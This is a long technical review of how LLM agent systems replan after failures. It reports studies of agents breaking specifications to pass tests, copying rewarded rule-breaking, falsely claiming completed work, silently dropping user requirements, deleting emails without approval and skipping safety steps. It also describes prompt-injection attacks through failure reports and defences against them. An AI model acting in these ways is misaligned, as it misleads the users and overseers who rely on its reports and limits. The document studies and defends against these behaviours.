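The system should repair the plan if doing so raises the probability that the plan is correct, and stop otherwise. Suppose a repair fixes an incorrect plan with probability α = 0.6 and breaks a correct one with probability β = 0.2. The gain is then zero when the plan's probability of being correct is b\* = α/(α + β) = 0.75. If that probability is 50%, another repair raises it by 20 percentage points. If it is already 90%, a repair lowers it by 12 points.

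To estimate b, Wu and colleagues ask a verifier model about the plan eight times and combine its votes with its known error rates. They estimate α and β from up to 300 earlier repairs with known outcomes.

They tested the rule mainly on solutions to math problems. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-3B initially solved 70.0% of the problems. After five repairs to every solution, only 11.6% were correct. With the stopping rule, the system made 0.72 repairs on average and reached 72.2%, but the gain over no repair could be due to chance. This was a deliberate stress test with a mismatched prompt, so the drop doesn't show how ordinary repairs affect accuracy. In a more favourable setting, five repairs raised accuracy from 74.0% to 87.5%, while the stopping rule raised it to 84.5%.

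b\* was 0.95 in the favourable setting and as low as 0.29 under stress, so a fixed number of repairs or a fixed level of confidence would be wrong in at least one of these settings. Even with a much more accurate verifier, five compulsory repairs cut accuracy on GSM8K from 72.7% to 9.7%.

The rule also needs a limit on the number of repairs. If C's price is unobtainable, b stays near zero and the estimated gain stays close to α. The true α for S4 is zero, but an estimate from other subtasks would be positive, so an agent following the rule would keep attempting repairs. Wu and colleagues capped repairs at five.

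The stopping rule also fails if the verifier can't tell good plans from bad ones. One Llama model accepted correct and incorrect solutions at nearly the same rate, and the rule lowered accuracy from 80.3% to 22.3%. For such cases, Wu and colleagues propose keeping the old solution unless a new one gets at least five more of the eight votes. With this margin, accuracy was 79.3%.

### Leaving a slightly worse plan alone

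A margin can also stop a planner from alternating between two plans. Howard (2025), in *The Irrational Machine*, describes robots on a grid that keep changing direction because two routes are almost equally good and tiny changes in the estimates reverse their order. His remedy is to switch only if

cost of new plan ≤ cost of current plan − Δ

where Δ is the minimum gain. The robot also commits to the first few steps of its chosen route, unless it meets a safety risk, a much better option or important new information.

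Suppose the planner expects the catalogue to take 10 minutes and the past orders 9.5. With a Δ of 2 minutes, it stays with the catalogue. As long as the estimates don't change, it can't switch from one plan to the other and back, because each would have to be at least two minutes quicker than the other. But if the catalogue fails and the planner still expects it to take 10 minutes, it may return to the catalogue after the past orders fail too. The margin prevents loops only if the planner updates its estimates after a failure.

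Tewari gives a reason for such margins using a model of repeated disruptions, which extends the threshold for a single failure. The model tracks mismatch, x, which is how poorly the plan fits the current situation, and patch debt, y, which is the number of repairs since the last new plan. In each period, the agent incurs a penalty of θ(x) for mismatch and Γ(y) for patch debt, and a disruption may increase x. A repair resets x to zero but adds one to y, while a new plan resets both. The agent can also continue with the plan unchanged or give up.

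If every change to the plan requires some minimum effort, and giving up isn't already the best choice, the agent should tolerate a small mismatch. For example, if the catalogue becomes a minute slower, looking for another source may take more time than it saves. Tewari solved the model numerically and found that more frequent disruptions made it worth tolerating more mismatch in 22 of 25 cases, probably because the next disruption would soon undo the benefit of a repair.

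As patch debt grows, repair becomes less attractive than a new plan. Tewari proves that a series of repairs must eventually give way to a rebuild, provided that the agent keeps revising the plan and

Γ(∞) − Γ(0) > κ_P + σ · δ_P · n − κ_R

The left side is how much the cost of patch debt can grow. On the right, κ_P is the fixed cost of a new plan, κ_R is the fixed cost of a repair, and σ · δ_P · n is the penalty for the actions a new plan changes.

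In one of the paper's examples, the right side is 3.2 + 0.6 − 0.35 = 3.45, and each repair adds 0.09 to the cost of every later period. The agent discounts costs by 5% per period, so an extra 0.09 in every later period is equivalent to a single cost of 1.8 now. If the agent never rebuilt, the debt from two repairs would be equivalent to 3.6 now. A rebuild can therefore reduce the total cost after only a few repairs, long before the debt adds 3.45 to the cost of a single period.

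If the extra work caused by patch debt levels off early enough, repairing forever can be the best policy. A company that runs the supplier report every week might reasonably fix one broken source after another for years. A repair that replaces three awkward subtasks with one would probably make the next repair easier, although Tewari assumes that repairs never reduce patch debt. The company would learn more by tracking whether repair times are rising than by counting repairs.

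## How repeated repairs drift from the user's goal

A repair can stop a loop and still give the user the wrong result. Suppose the planner can't get C's price, so it removes S4 and rewrites the instructions for S6 and S7 to cover two suppliers. Every remaining subtask can now succeed, and the orchestrator can mark the plan complete, even though the user asked for three prices.

Goal drift is a growing difference between what the revised plan would deliver and what the user asked for. It can take four forms.

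| What happens to a requirement | Example in the supplier report |
|---|---|
| The planner drops it | The table covers only A and B |
| The planner weakens it | C's price comes from last year's catalogue |
| The planner replaces it with something easier to check | The final check accepts any three positive numbers |
| An agent falsely reports it as met | The email promises three current prices when C's is old |

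Removing S4 drops a requirement, but the result may still be acceptable. If the email gives two prices and explains that C's price is behind a login, the user can supply a password, phone C or decide that two prices are enough. If the email gives the same two prices without the explanation, the user may choose between A and B without realising that C is missing. Both emails can come from the same task graph, so checking the graph's shape can't distinguish them.

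Many repairs change the plan without changing the task. *What Counts as the Same Task?* (2026) gives the example of a payment that an agent can make by several approved routes. If one route is disabled, the task stays the same because another route leads to the same outcome. In the supplier report, the agent could similarly get C's price from a catalogue that lists the same current price, but leaving C out of the table would produce a different outcome.

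### Who may change the request

The planner can choose a different source for C's price, but only the user, or someone the user has authorised, should decide that C's price is unnecessary. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes a similar rule for companies, under which each important decision has a written contract that only its named owner can change. If the required data is missing or out of date, the problem goes back to the owner, who may approve an equivalent source or narrow the task.

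The user could also give permission in advance, for example by asking for three prices "or two if one is unavailable". But the user may not have the authority to give that permission. If company policy requires three quotations, the user can't waive that rule by accepting a shorter table.

### Three small repairs

Suppose the user asked for each supplier's current price for the same product. The planner makes three repairs and compares each new plan only with the one before it.

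| Repair | Why the planner made it | Change from the previous plan | Requirements unmet in the original request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C's site needs a login | Take C's price from last year's catalogue | Current price |
| 2 | The catalogue doesn't list the product | Use C's most similar product | Current price, same product |
| 3 | The final check finds that the products don't match | Check only for three positive numbers | Current price, same product |

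Each repair looks minor by itself. All three pass if the rule is that a repair may lose at most one requirement compared with the previous plan, but the second fails if the planner compares it with the original request. The third loses no further requirement, but it removes the check that would have caught the mismatch, so S8 can email the table with the mismatch undetected.

More generally, let d measure the difference between what two plans deliver, and let Π₀ be a plan that meets the original request. If every repair stays within ε of the previous plan, then after k repairs

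d(Π₀, Πₖ) ≤ kε

If the planner accepts a difference of up to ε in each repair, ten repairs can add up to a difference of 10ε. This is the worst case, since a later repair may restore something that an earlier one lost. A repair budget limits the total, but a budget of ten repairs still allows 10ε. Comparing every plan with the original, Π₀, instead of with the previous plan keeps the total difference within ε. Plan stability doesn't solve the problem, because a repair can change only one check and still move the plan away from the user's goal.

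Requirements can disappear in a similar way when an agent summarises its own history. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied agents that replaced their history with a summary whenever it grew too long. On a software-building benchmark, the request contained three rules about how to do the work. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Each summary drew on the previous one, so later summaries could not recover a lost rule. Part of the increase may come from the mix of models, because only runs with many summaries contribute to the later averages. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73.

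In 44 real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found that the next summary lost 6.2% of users' requirements about what to build, but 36.8% of their instructions about what not to do or touch. An agent can often recover a lost requirement from its files, but an instruction not to contact supplier C does not appear in the table. Salle and colleagues studied summaries rather than repairs to a task graph, but a planner that works from a summary of the last plan faces the same risk.

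### When the task can't be done

A planner is most likely to need a weaker goal when the original one cannot be achieved. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested what agents do at that point. They ran agents on websites, office software and coding tasks, then froze each run just before a decision that might go wrong. Each model received the instruction, the history and the current screen, and chose the next action. A judge model classified the action as faithful, incomplete or hallucinated.

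One group of cases had goals that were impossible in the environment, such as filling in a field that didn't exist. The faithful response was to report the problem. Instead, agents hallucinated 35% to 65% of their actions, depending on the model, compared with 26% to 44% across the whole benchmark. They clicked buttons that weren't there or assumed that an earlier step had worked. In a case from another group, an agent failed to open a conversation with one colleague, assumed it had succeeded and sent that colleague's password to someone else.

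MIRAGE-Bench tests one action at a time, so an agent that made a bad choice had no chance to recover. Its judge agreed with human labels only about 76% of the time. The models it tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are old by late 2026. The results show how agents respond to an impossible goal, but no agent had to revise a plan.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) studied whether agents replace a requirement with something easier to check. It changed the tests in coding tasks to contradict the written specification and told agents to put the specification first. An agent could pass only by breaking the specification, so every pass counted as a violation. On tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time when one expected value was wrong and 54% of the time when two tests contradicted each other. On short programming puzzles with one wrong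 value, it passed 2.9% of the time.

Letting agents submit several times, with feedback after each failure, is close to repeated repair. In one comparison, it raised the average violation rate on the contradictory software tasks from 33% to 38%, and the success rate on the ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%.

Newer models still do this, but the rates vary widely with the setup. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 small programming tasks, each with four sound tests and one that contradicted the specification. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 never broke the specification, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 86% of runs, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. These three models clearly disclosed the conflict in only 27% of runs, although they recognised it in their reasoning in 95%. Telling the agents about repeated failures had no statistically reliable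 effect.

The prompt was partly responsible for the violations. Agents were told to follow the specification, but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence giving the specification priority, none of the 280 further runs across seven models violated it. For those tasks, the original violation rates seem to reflect unclear priorities more than a fixed tendency to abandon the user's goal.

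Claude Sonnet 5.5 had no violations in Ozer and Nti's 120 runs, but even that result doesn't carry over to other tasks. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) found violations by the same model in 39 of 90 puzzles with one wrong test value.

Once one relaxed result is accepted, others may follow. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave teams of agents similar coding problems and a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record showed a rule-breaking solution marked "accepted", 94% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents also broke the rule, compared with 4% when it showed only honest work. Marking the solution as rejected reduced the copying but didn't stop it. By contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted violation.

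Vaid's agents were copying solutions rather than revising plans, but an orchestrator that marks last year's price as "completed" could set a similar precedent. In the experiment, agents that had seen an accepted violation broke the rule on a new problem 70% of the time if they continued the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%. Starting a new planner with the original request and a short account of the failures may therefore carry over less drift than passing on the full history.

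Models also differ in how openly they change a user's requirements in everyday tasks. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) observed 18 models on 86 such tasks, including travel planning. When requirements conflicted, most GPT and Claude models explained the problem and offered an alternative. Qwen models, and especially Google models, more often changed or violated a requirement without making this clear.

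Of the work covered here, only Aghzal and colleagues took measurements before and after replanning. When their web agents replanned in a formal language, they left out more of the human-written steps. When the agents replanned in ordinary language, the share of missing steps barely changed, from 4.2% to 4.0%, but the share of steps with no human counterpart rose from 29.4% to 35.0%. These figures don't establish that the agents drifted from the goal, because a missing step isn't necessarily a missing requirement and task success improved.

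### Drift over long runs

An agent can also drift from a goal that is still achievable. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. In one setting, an agent had to maximise profits temporarily, then return to its main goal of reducing emissions. This resembles a repair in which an agent has to get a password and then go back to collecting prices.

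Arike and colleagues measured two kinds of drift: buying the wrong stocks, and failing to sell wrong stocks left over from the temporary phase. Drift from failing to sell was usually larger. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a temporary phase of only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in its purchases in 240 runs, although it sometimes failed to sell old holdings. In the supplier report, the equivalent of failing to sell would be leaving an estimated price in the table after C's real price arrived.

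The length of the history didn't explain most of this drift, since replacing the temporary phase with a single long message of repeated text produced much less of it. Replacing the agent's earlier responses with nonsense produced more, which suggests that agents tend to continue patterns in their own history. This explanation remains tentative because most of the correlations behind it weren't statistically significant.

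Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They measured drift at each step as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) / total budget

If an agent has invested all its money, its drift score is the share held in the wrong stocks. All the newer models stayed close to zero for 30 steps, even when messages from investors urged them towards the other goal. But when they took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. After a 32-step temporary phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero within ten steps of taking over. Most of the others put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones.

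The effect was weaker when agents had to order patients in a simulated emergency room, where most models recovered from the inherited history. Both studies are relevant to replanning because a planner often inherits another agent's work, and correcting the next step doesn't correct what that agent has already done. However, neither study involved a task graph or a failed subtask.

In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), agents often made some progress and then moved away from every known route to a solution. This was the largest category of planning failure for GPT-5.4, at 72.4%. An agent that leaves these routes may still be pursuing the user's goal, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents abandon it.

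### False reports of completion

Agents misreport how much work they finished even when the task is possible. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on reviewing sets of files that fit within their context limits. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, although reading one distinctive line was enough for a file to count as opened. In 80.4% of those runs, the final report either claimed a full review or didn't mention that the review was incomplete.

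This test measured reporting rather than replanning, but the same behaviour would hide a dropped supplier. The reports also concealed real mistakes, as agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' claims with the recorded state of simulated personal apps and found that false claims of success accounted for 75.8% of failures among agent designs that explicitly signal completion.

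### Keeping the original request

The simplest safeguard is to store the user's exact words where agents can't edit them and compare every revised plan with that text. This would catch the second repair in the example. It also protects against summaries that omit instructions. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes an experiment in which a user asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told. After the context was summarized, the agent deleted ten emails without approval. The paper proposes extracting such constraints and storing them separately from the summary.

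A stored request can be vague or out of date. "Three suppliers' prices" leaves unclear whether to include tax, and a user who later asks for dollars instead of euros has legitimately changed the goal. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao et al., 2026) found that average task scores fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as users replaced or withdrew more instructions during a conversation. On a separate test, keeping an explicit list of the requirements still in force raised the average from 0.367 to 0.467. The system should keep the original wording of the request alongside this list so that it can trace each change to a message from the user.

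Checking only the newest requirement can miss failures in earlier ones. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), 11.4% of requirements that had already worked failed a later check. Rechecking everything after each repair takes more time and tokens, and a model doing the check may miss a weakened requirement. Checking only at the end takes less of both but, according to *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), may reveal the drift only after the agent has spent substantial effort.

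The planner can make these checks more precise by linking each requirement to the subtasks that meet it and the evidence that would show it was met. C's price would link to S4, with a dated page naming the product as evidence. If a repair removes S4, that requirement has no subtask left, and ordinary software can reject the plan. This works only if the planner lists the requirements in enough detail. If it records only "supplier prices", S2 and S3 still match and the loss of S4 goes unnoticed. A link also can't show that a subtask was done properly. An instruction not to contact C has no subtask to link to, so the system has to check it against every action.

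### Asking before relaxing a requirement

A rule against silent relaxation would let the planner weaken or drop a requirement only with permission and a record of the change. The rule is easy to put in a prompt, but the results are inconsistent. The strictest prompt in ImpossibleBench reduced GPT-5's violations from 92% to 1% on contradictory puzzles, but only from 66% to 54% on larger software tasks. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which tests agents on machine-learning tasks, a prompt about valid methods reduced violations by about 6 percentage points from above 50%. The orchestrator should therefore enforce the rule where it can, by rejecting any plan with an unmet requirement unless the user has approved the change. This can block useful work if the user is away.

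Giving the agent a way to ask for help may work better than a prohibition alone. When Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and flag a faulty task for a person, GPT-5's violation rate on the contradictory software tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. To know when to use this option, an agent must recognise that a task is impossible, which agents in FeasiGen often failed to do.

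The question also has to be useful. In *HoosierHelp* (2026), an agent looking for local tax help found nothing that matched the user's postcode and available hours. It widened the search area without asking whether the user would change the location or the hours, even though the user had an acceptable alternative in mind. For S4, "May I continue?" is much less useful than "C's price needs a password. Can you supply one, or would you accept a report with only A and B?"

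*AWARE-US* (2026) describes an agent that tries to ask fewer questions by estimating how much each requirement matters to the user. If no option meets every requirement, the agent relaxes the least important first. This is better than dropping whichever requirement most easily produces a result, but the change may not help. For example, if the user cares least about having one currency, relaxing that requirement still won't produce C's price. The planner should therefore relax the least important of the requirements that conflict. It may also misjudge what the user values, so it should still ask the user directly before making an important change.

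If the user doesn't answer, the system can deliver a partial result. This preserves completed work, but the agent may not report what is missing. Ghosh found that agents named the violation in all 55 cases when asked for a final report, while Sonnet and Opus mentioned none of their 52 without being asked. But Smyth and colleagues also asked agents to explain what their reviews covered, and most of the incomplete reviews still misled the reader. Where possible, the orchestrator should list the missing items from its own records. It should also mark C's price as missing in the table itself, because the user may forward the table without the email that explains it.

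## Replanning when failure reports may be malicious

An orchestrator can list missing items from its own records, but it has no record of what happened on supplier C's site. Only the agent on S4 has seen the login page, so the planner needs that agent's report to choose a repair. A malicious agent can use the report to steer the new plan.

Researchers call this control hijacking. It works because the planner is a language model, and language models sometimes follow instructions in text that they should only treat as information, a weakness known as prompt injection. An honest agent can cause the same problem by passing on text that someone else planted on a web page. The attacker may have any of three aims:

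- **Integrity:** the system produces a wrong result or does something the user didn't ask for, such as emailing a table with a false price.
- **Confidentiality:** private data, such as the company's past orders, reaches someone who shouldn't have it.
- **Availability:** the user loses a result or a service, so the table never arrives.

### Models do what failure messages tell them

Even honest failure messages strongly influence what a model does next. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, made tool calls fail and varied the message that came back. (MCP is a standard for connecting models to tools.) They tested five OpenAI models, which could act only through the tools provided.

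When a login had expired and the error message gave only the cause, the models recovered in 82% of trials. Adding an instruction to run a terminal command, which these models couldn't do, cut recovery to 45%. GPT-6 Astra's recovery rate fell from 75% to 6%, although it had a login tool that would have solved the problem.

Removing all advice is only a partial remedy. Models that received only the cause of a failure never recovered from a missing permission, and they recovered from a rate limit in 5% of trials. A message that named the right tool call raised these rates to 53% and 88%, respectively. A planner may therefore need advice about what to do next, but it shouldn't take that advice from an agent it can't trust.

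### Reading everything or fixing the plan in advance

Magentic-One's Orchestrator reads every agent's reply in full. If the agent on S4 reports that C has moved its prices to a trade catalogue, the Orchestrator can change the plan. But it has no defence against a malicious instruction in the same reply.

In the opposite design, the system writes the plan from the user's request before any agent reads outside data, and that data can't change the steps. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) calls this "plan-then-execute". Text on C's site can't add a step to the plan, but it can still change the inputs to existing steps, so a false price can end up in the email from S8.

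A fixed plan also cannot handle an unexpected login page. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested defences on 60 tasks that require planning during the run, such as shopping and managing code. CaMeL, which turns the request into a program and runs only that program, let no attacks succeed, but it completed no tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. Without a defence, GPT-4o completed 53.3% of the tasks, and 37.8% of attacks succeeded. With DRIFT, which starts from a plan but can update it, GPT-4o completed 30.0% of the tasks, and 0.8% of attacks succeeded.

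CaMeL's perfect security score is weak evidence of security here, because an agent that gets nothing done gives an attacker little to exploit. An older benchmark, AgentDojo, mostly failed to reveal the problem because only 6 of its 97 tasks need replanning.

Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Architecting Secure AI Agents* that general-purpose agents have to replan because a planner can't write branches for every possible failure in advance. They add that an attacker who controls the signal for choosing among prewritten branches can still steer the run. They conclude that the hard part of replanning is telling a legitimate change from a malicious one.

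ControlValve allows some replanning within limits set before the run. It uses the user's request to derive a grammar that specifies which agents may run and in what order, along with rules for the instructions each agent may receive. If a proposed step breaks the grammar or the rules, ControlValve can choose another agent that the grammar permits. For S4, it could switch to a catalogue-search agent only if the grammar already included one. Mallick and colleagues argue that a grammar loose enough to cover every possible failure would permit almost anything, and that generating a new grammar from the agents' replies would let a malicious reply influence the rules.

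### Kaer's fixed list of conditions

Kaer lets the planner change the plan during the run but restricts what the failed agent can report to it. The agent chooses from a list of 13 conditions written before deployment.

| What went wrong | Conditions on the list |
|---|---|
| Access, time or permission | A service failed temporarily; a service refused access; the agent never replied; a limit on time or calls ran out; the agent lacks a needed capability |
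| The instruction | It is ambiguous; one of its details is wrong; no result can satisfy its constraints |
| The inputs | An input is missing; an input lacks a needed value; evidence contradicts an earlier output |
| The result | The agent couldn't find the information; the agent has an answer but couldn't confirm it |

The approach follows *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025). In that paper's systems, the model that reads untrusted data can send only numbers, true-or-false values and preset choices to the model that acts. None of these can carry a new instruction. In Kaer, an agent can report any combination of 12 conditions, not counting an agent's failure to reply, which only the software reports. An agent can therefore send at most 2¹² − 1 = 4,095 different failure reports, whereas in ordinary language it could write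 a practically unlimited number.

For the supplier report, Kaer would work like this:

1. The user submits the request with a list of permitted capabilities, such as web browsing and email. The planner writes a short plan, in which S2, S3 and S4 run one after another.
2. The agent on S4 reaches the login page and reports that the service refused access. A gateway, a program that sits between agents and their tools, adds any failures it recorded itself.
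3. The orchestrator checks the repair budget, which covers failures anywhere in the task.
4. If any of the budget is left, the planner proposes a repair, or abandons the task.
5. The orchestrator asks the user about any capability in the repair that isn't on the permitted list.
6. If the repaired plan passes the policy checks, the run continues. If it fails, the planner receives the reasons and tries again, until it reaches a limit on consecutive rejections.

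The planner can read the request, the permitted capabilities, the list of agents, the plan and its statuses, earlier repairs, the remaining budget and the reported conditions. It can't read any subtask output or agent-written text, including the failed agent's progress report. For each condition, the planner gets repair operators suggested by Kaer's designers instead of advice from the failed agent.

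### Policy checks and permission from the user

Kaer checks the first plan and every revision against the same policies. Let C(S) be the capabilities that the plan gives to subtask S, U the capabilities the user permitted for the whole task, and X(S) any extra ones the user has approved for S. Every subtask must satisfy

C(S) ⊆ capabilities that its agent offers

C(S) ⊆ U ∪ X(S)

If S uses the output of another subtask R, S's agent must also be on the list of agents that may receive output from R's agent. A repair therefore can't send the company's past orders to an agent outside that list, whatever led the planner to propose it. The rule against unused outputs also applies.

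These conditions don't cover rules about the order of actions, such as a rule that someone must approve the table before S8 sends it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks such rules with a model checker, a program that explores every path through a plan. If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives that path as a counterexample and repairs the plan. This repeats until the plan passes or the repair budget runs out. The check happens before any tool runs, so it can catch a missing approval early. But CaMeLoT builds on CaMeL's fixed plans and has no step for replanning after S4 meets the login page. Kaer could use a similar check on its revised plans.

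If the planner proposes a repair that uses past orders and that capability isn't in U, the user has to approve it. The approval applies to one subtask and one agent and lapses if the planner reassigns the subtask. If the user refuses, Kaer rejects the repair and won't accept it again for that failure.

Questions like this interrupt the user, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. A planner that knows the policy can avoid some of these questions. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found that such a planner relied less on human oversight and completed more tasks than defences that enforced the same policies without telling the planner. Kaer's planner also receives the user's policy, but Mallick and colleagues don't report how often it needed approval.

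### The Cintra benchmark

Mallick and colleagues built a benchmark called Cintra to test replanning under attack. It has 14 tasks, each with an obstacle that the request doesn't mention. In one, the system has to collect 30 product prices from a shop that limits how many requests each client can make. In another, it has to report quarterly revenue that appears only on an investor web page.

Cintra also has 14 attacker objectives, of which eight concern integrity, two confidentiality and four availability. The malicious agent is always the one that reads files, because every task uses it. Pairing each objective with the tasks that suit it gives 164 combinations. With five runs of each, every system faced 820 attack trials and 70 benign trials per model.

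The table gives the share of attacks blocked, then the share of benign trials completed. In "Kaer with free text", the planner reads a written failure report instead of the fixed conditions, and the rest of the system is the same.

| System | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | 35.0% / 91.4% | 47.8% / 78.6% | 50.1% / 84.3% |
| ControlValve | 69.8% / 54.3% | 80.4% / 34.3% | 78.7% / 54.3% |
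| ControlValve without its rules | 42.2% / 75.7% | 59.1% / 68.6% | 60.2% / 55.7% |
| Kaer with free text | 75.7% / 74.3% | 76.3% / 60.0% | 72.3% / 51.4% |
| Kaer | 92.3% / 64.3% | 88.0% / 65.7% | 79.9% / 41.4% |

Across the three models, replacing free text with fixed conditions cut successful attacks from 620 to 326 out of 2,460. It also lowered completed benign trials from 130 to 120 out of 210. The effect on benign trials is uncertain, because Kaer completed more of them than the free-text version on GPT-5.6 Terra and fewer on the other two models.

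Kaer's advantage over ControlValve depends heavily on the model. On GPT-5.6 Sol, Kaer blocked far more attacks but completed only slightly more benign trials (45 to 38). On DeepSeek V4 Pro, it blocked just 1.2 percentage points more attacks than ControlValve and completed the fewest benign trials of all five systems. In about a third of the benign trials that Kaer failed on DeepSeek, every subtask had reported success.

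The overall figures also hide large differences between objectives. These are some of the attack success rates on GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Attacker's aim | Kaer | ControlValve | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the task early (integrity) | 0% | 59% | 70% |
| Leave out a needed agent (availability) | 0% | 80% | 54% |
| Send files to an outsider (confidentiality) | 7% | 1% | 83% |
| Lock a database (availability) | 20% | 5% | 90% |
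| Skip assigned work unnoticed (integrity) | 34% | 17% | 0% |

ControlValve applies its rules to the instructions that agents receive, so it is good at stopping harmful actions but can't detect that someone has removed a step. Kaer does well against attacks that remove steps because its planner never reads the attacker's argument for removing them.

Mallick and colleagues designed both Kaer and the benchmark, Cintra, which mostly tests the part of the system that Kaer protects. Cintra counts an attack as blocked whenever the attacker misses its objective, even if the user gets no useful result, so the scores don't show how often Kaer would finish the supplier report while under attack.

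### Facts that the list can't carry

On both GPT-5.6 models, Kaer solved the same 8 of the 14 tasks and completed few trials of the other six. Those six mostly depended on something an agent learned during the run, such as where the missing data was. If the agent on S4 finds a notice that C's prices have moved to a particular trade catalogue, it can report that it couldn't find the information, but it can't name the catalogue. The planner has to guess and may use up the whole repair budget. The free-text version and Magentic-One completed tasks like this because their planners could read the location.

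To let more information through, Xiang and colleagues suggest that a planner could use what agents found to propose a change, and a separate model would judge whether the change fits the user's request. The judge would see the proposed change in a structured form, but not the web page behind it. For S4, it might see a proposal to replace C's site with a named catalogue. Xiang and colleagues don't test this, and an attacker could still suggest a catalogue that looks relevant but contains false prices.

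Another option is to train the model to ignore malicious instructions while still using the facts around them. *SecPO* (2026) reports that a Qwen model trained this way completed 43 of AgentDyn's 60 tasks, the same number as the untrained version. In one task, the trained model found that a pair of shoes was rated 3.2, below the user's minimum of 4.0, and bought a better-rated pair within the budget. Attacks that the training had not covered also succeeded much less often, but unlike a fixed list, training can't guarantee that no malicious instruction will get through. In Li and colleagues' tests, an earlier model with similar training completed 55.0% of the tasks, and 9.0% of attacks on it succeeded.

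### False reports that fit the list

The list limits what an agent can say, but the report can be false. An agent with full access to C's site can still report that the site refused access, and the planner will look for another route. Jacob and colleagues explicitly exclude such false data from the threats their method covers.

Against Kaer on GPT-5.6 Sol, 23% of attempts to move a subtask to the attacker's preferred agent succeeded. This figure may overstate the harm, because the planner often chose that agent for its ability to do the work. An attacker who knows the list could also choose conditions that tend to produce the repairs it wants. Mallick and colleagues argue that the policies and the repair budget limit this but don't prevent it. They report no success rate for an attacker who knows the list.

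A false report of success is a bigger problem for Kaer, which doesn't check outputs and replans only after a failure. Magentic-One caught every case of skipped work on the two GPT-5.6 models but missed a few on DeepSeek V4 Pro. It reads each reply, which exposes it to malicious text but also lets it detect missing work.

Kaer restricts only what reaches the planner, so an output marked as successful can also carry malicious text to the next agent. When Mallick and colleagues made the malicious agent always report success, Kaer and its free-text version let through nearly the same number of attacks. When the agent always reported failure, Kaer had its lowest attack rates on all three models.

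### Checking reports of success

Mallick and colleagues then had a language model check each subtask after it reported success. The model reads the user's request and the subtask's instruction, inputs and output. It either accepts the output or rejects it and selects conditions from the same fixed list. The planner still receives only those conditions.

When the malicious agent always reported success, the check raised the share of attacks blocked from 86.6% to 96.8% on GPT-5.6 Sol and from 87.0% to 96.8% on GPT-5.6 Terra. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 92.3% in the main results, where the agent could choose between reporting success and failure. Most of the remaining attacks moved a subtask to another agent after the check had rejected the output.

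The check had little effect on benign work with the GPT-5.6 models. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, it raised completed trials from 29 to 38 out of 70, the same as ControlValve, because the DeepSeek agents had more often reported success with a wrong output. The check requires an extra model call for every subtask reported as successful. Like other checks by a second model, it probably wouldn't catch a plausible false price for C.

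The checking model reads text from agents, so an attacker can try to influence its verdict. Mallick and colleagues argue that this gives the attacker no new power over the planner. Wrongly accepting an output has the same effect as not checking it, and rejecting one produces only conditions that the agent could have reported itself.

This argument is convincing for the malicious agent's own subtask, but less so for later ones. The check on S6 also reads the price from S4, so malicious text in S4's output might cause the check to reject honest work on S6. The attacker might also make S6 fail without the check, by misleading the agent on S6, and the experiments don't separate these two routes.

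### Failures that contain no malicious text

An attacker may not need to send the planner anything. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines what agents do when a protective step fails, such as a file scan before an upload or a backup before an edit. The researchers tested seven models on 12 kinds of task without changing the instructions.

Agents went on without the protection in 41 of 249 runs when the fault hit the protective step, compared with 9 of 247 when it hit a random step. The second rate was lower partly because agents ran into the random faults less often. In 39 of the 50 runs where agents went on without the protection, they still completed the user's task, so checking only the final result would have missed the problem. Agents also skipped protections in a third of the runs with no fault, so failures made an existing weakness worse.

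Kaer's fixed list wouldn't prevent this, because the failure report is true. Its policy conditions might not catch it either, since a plan can omit a safety check without exceeding any permission.

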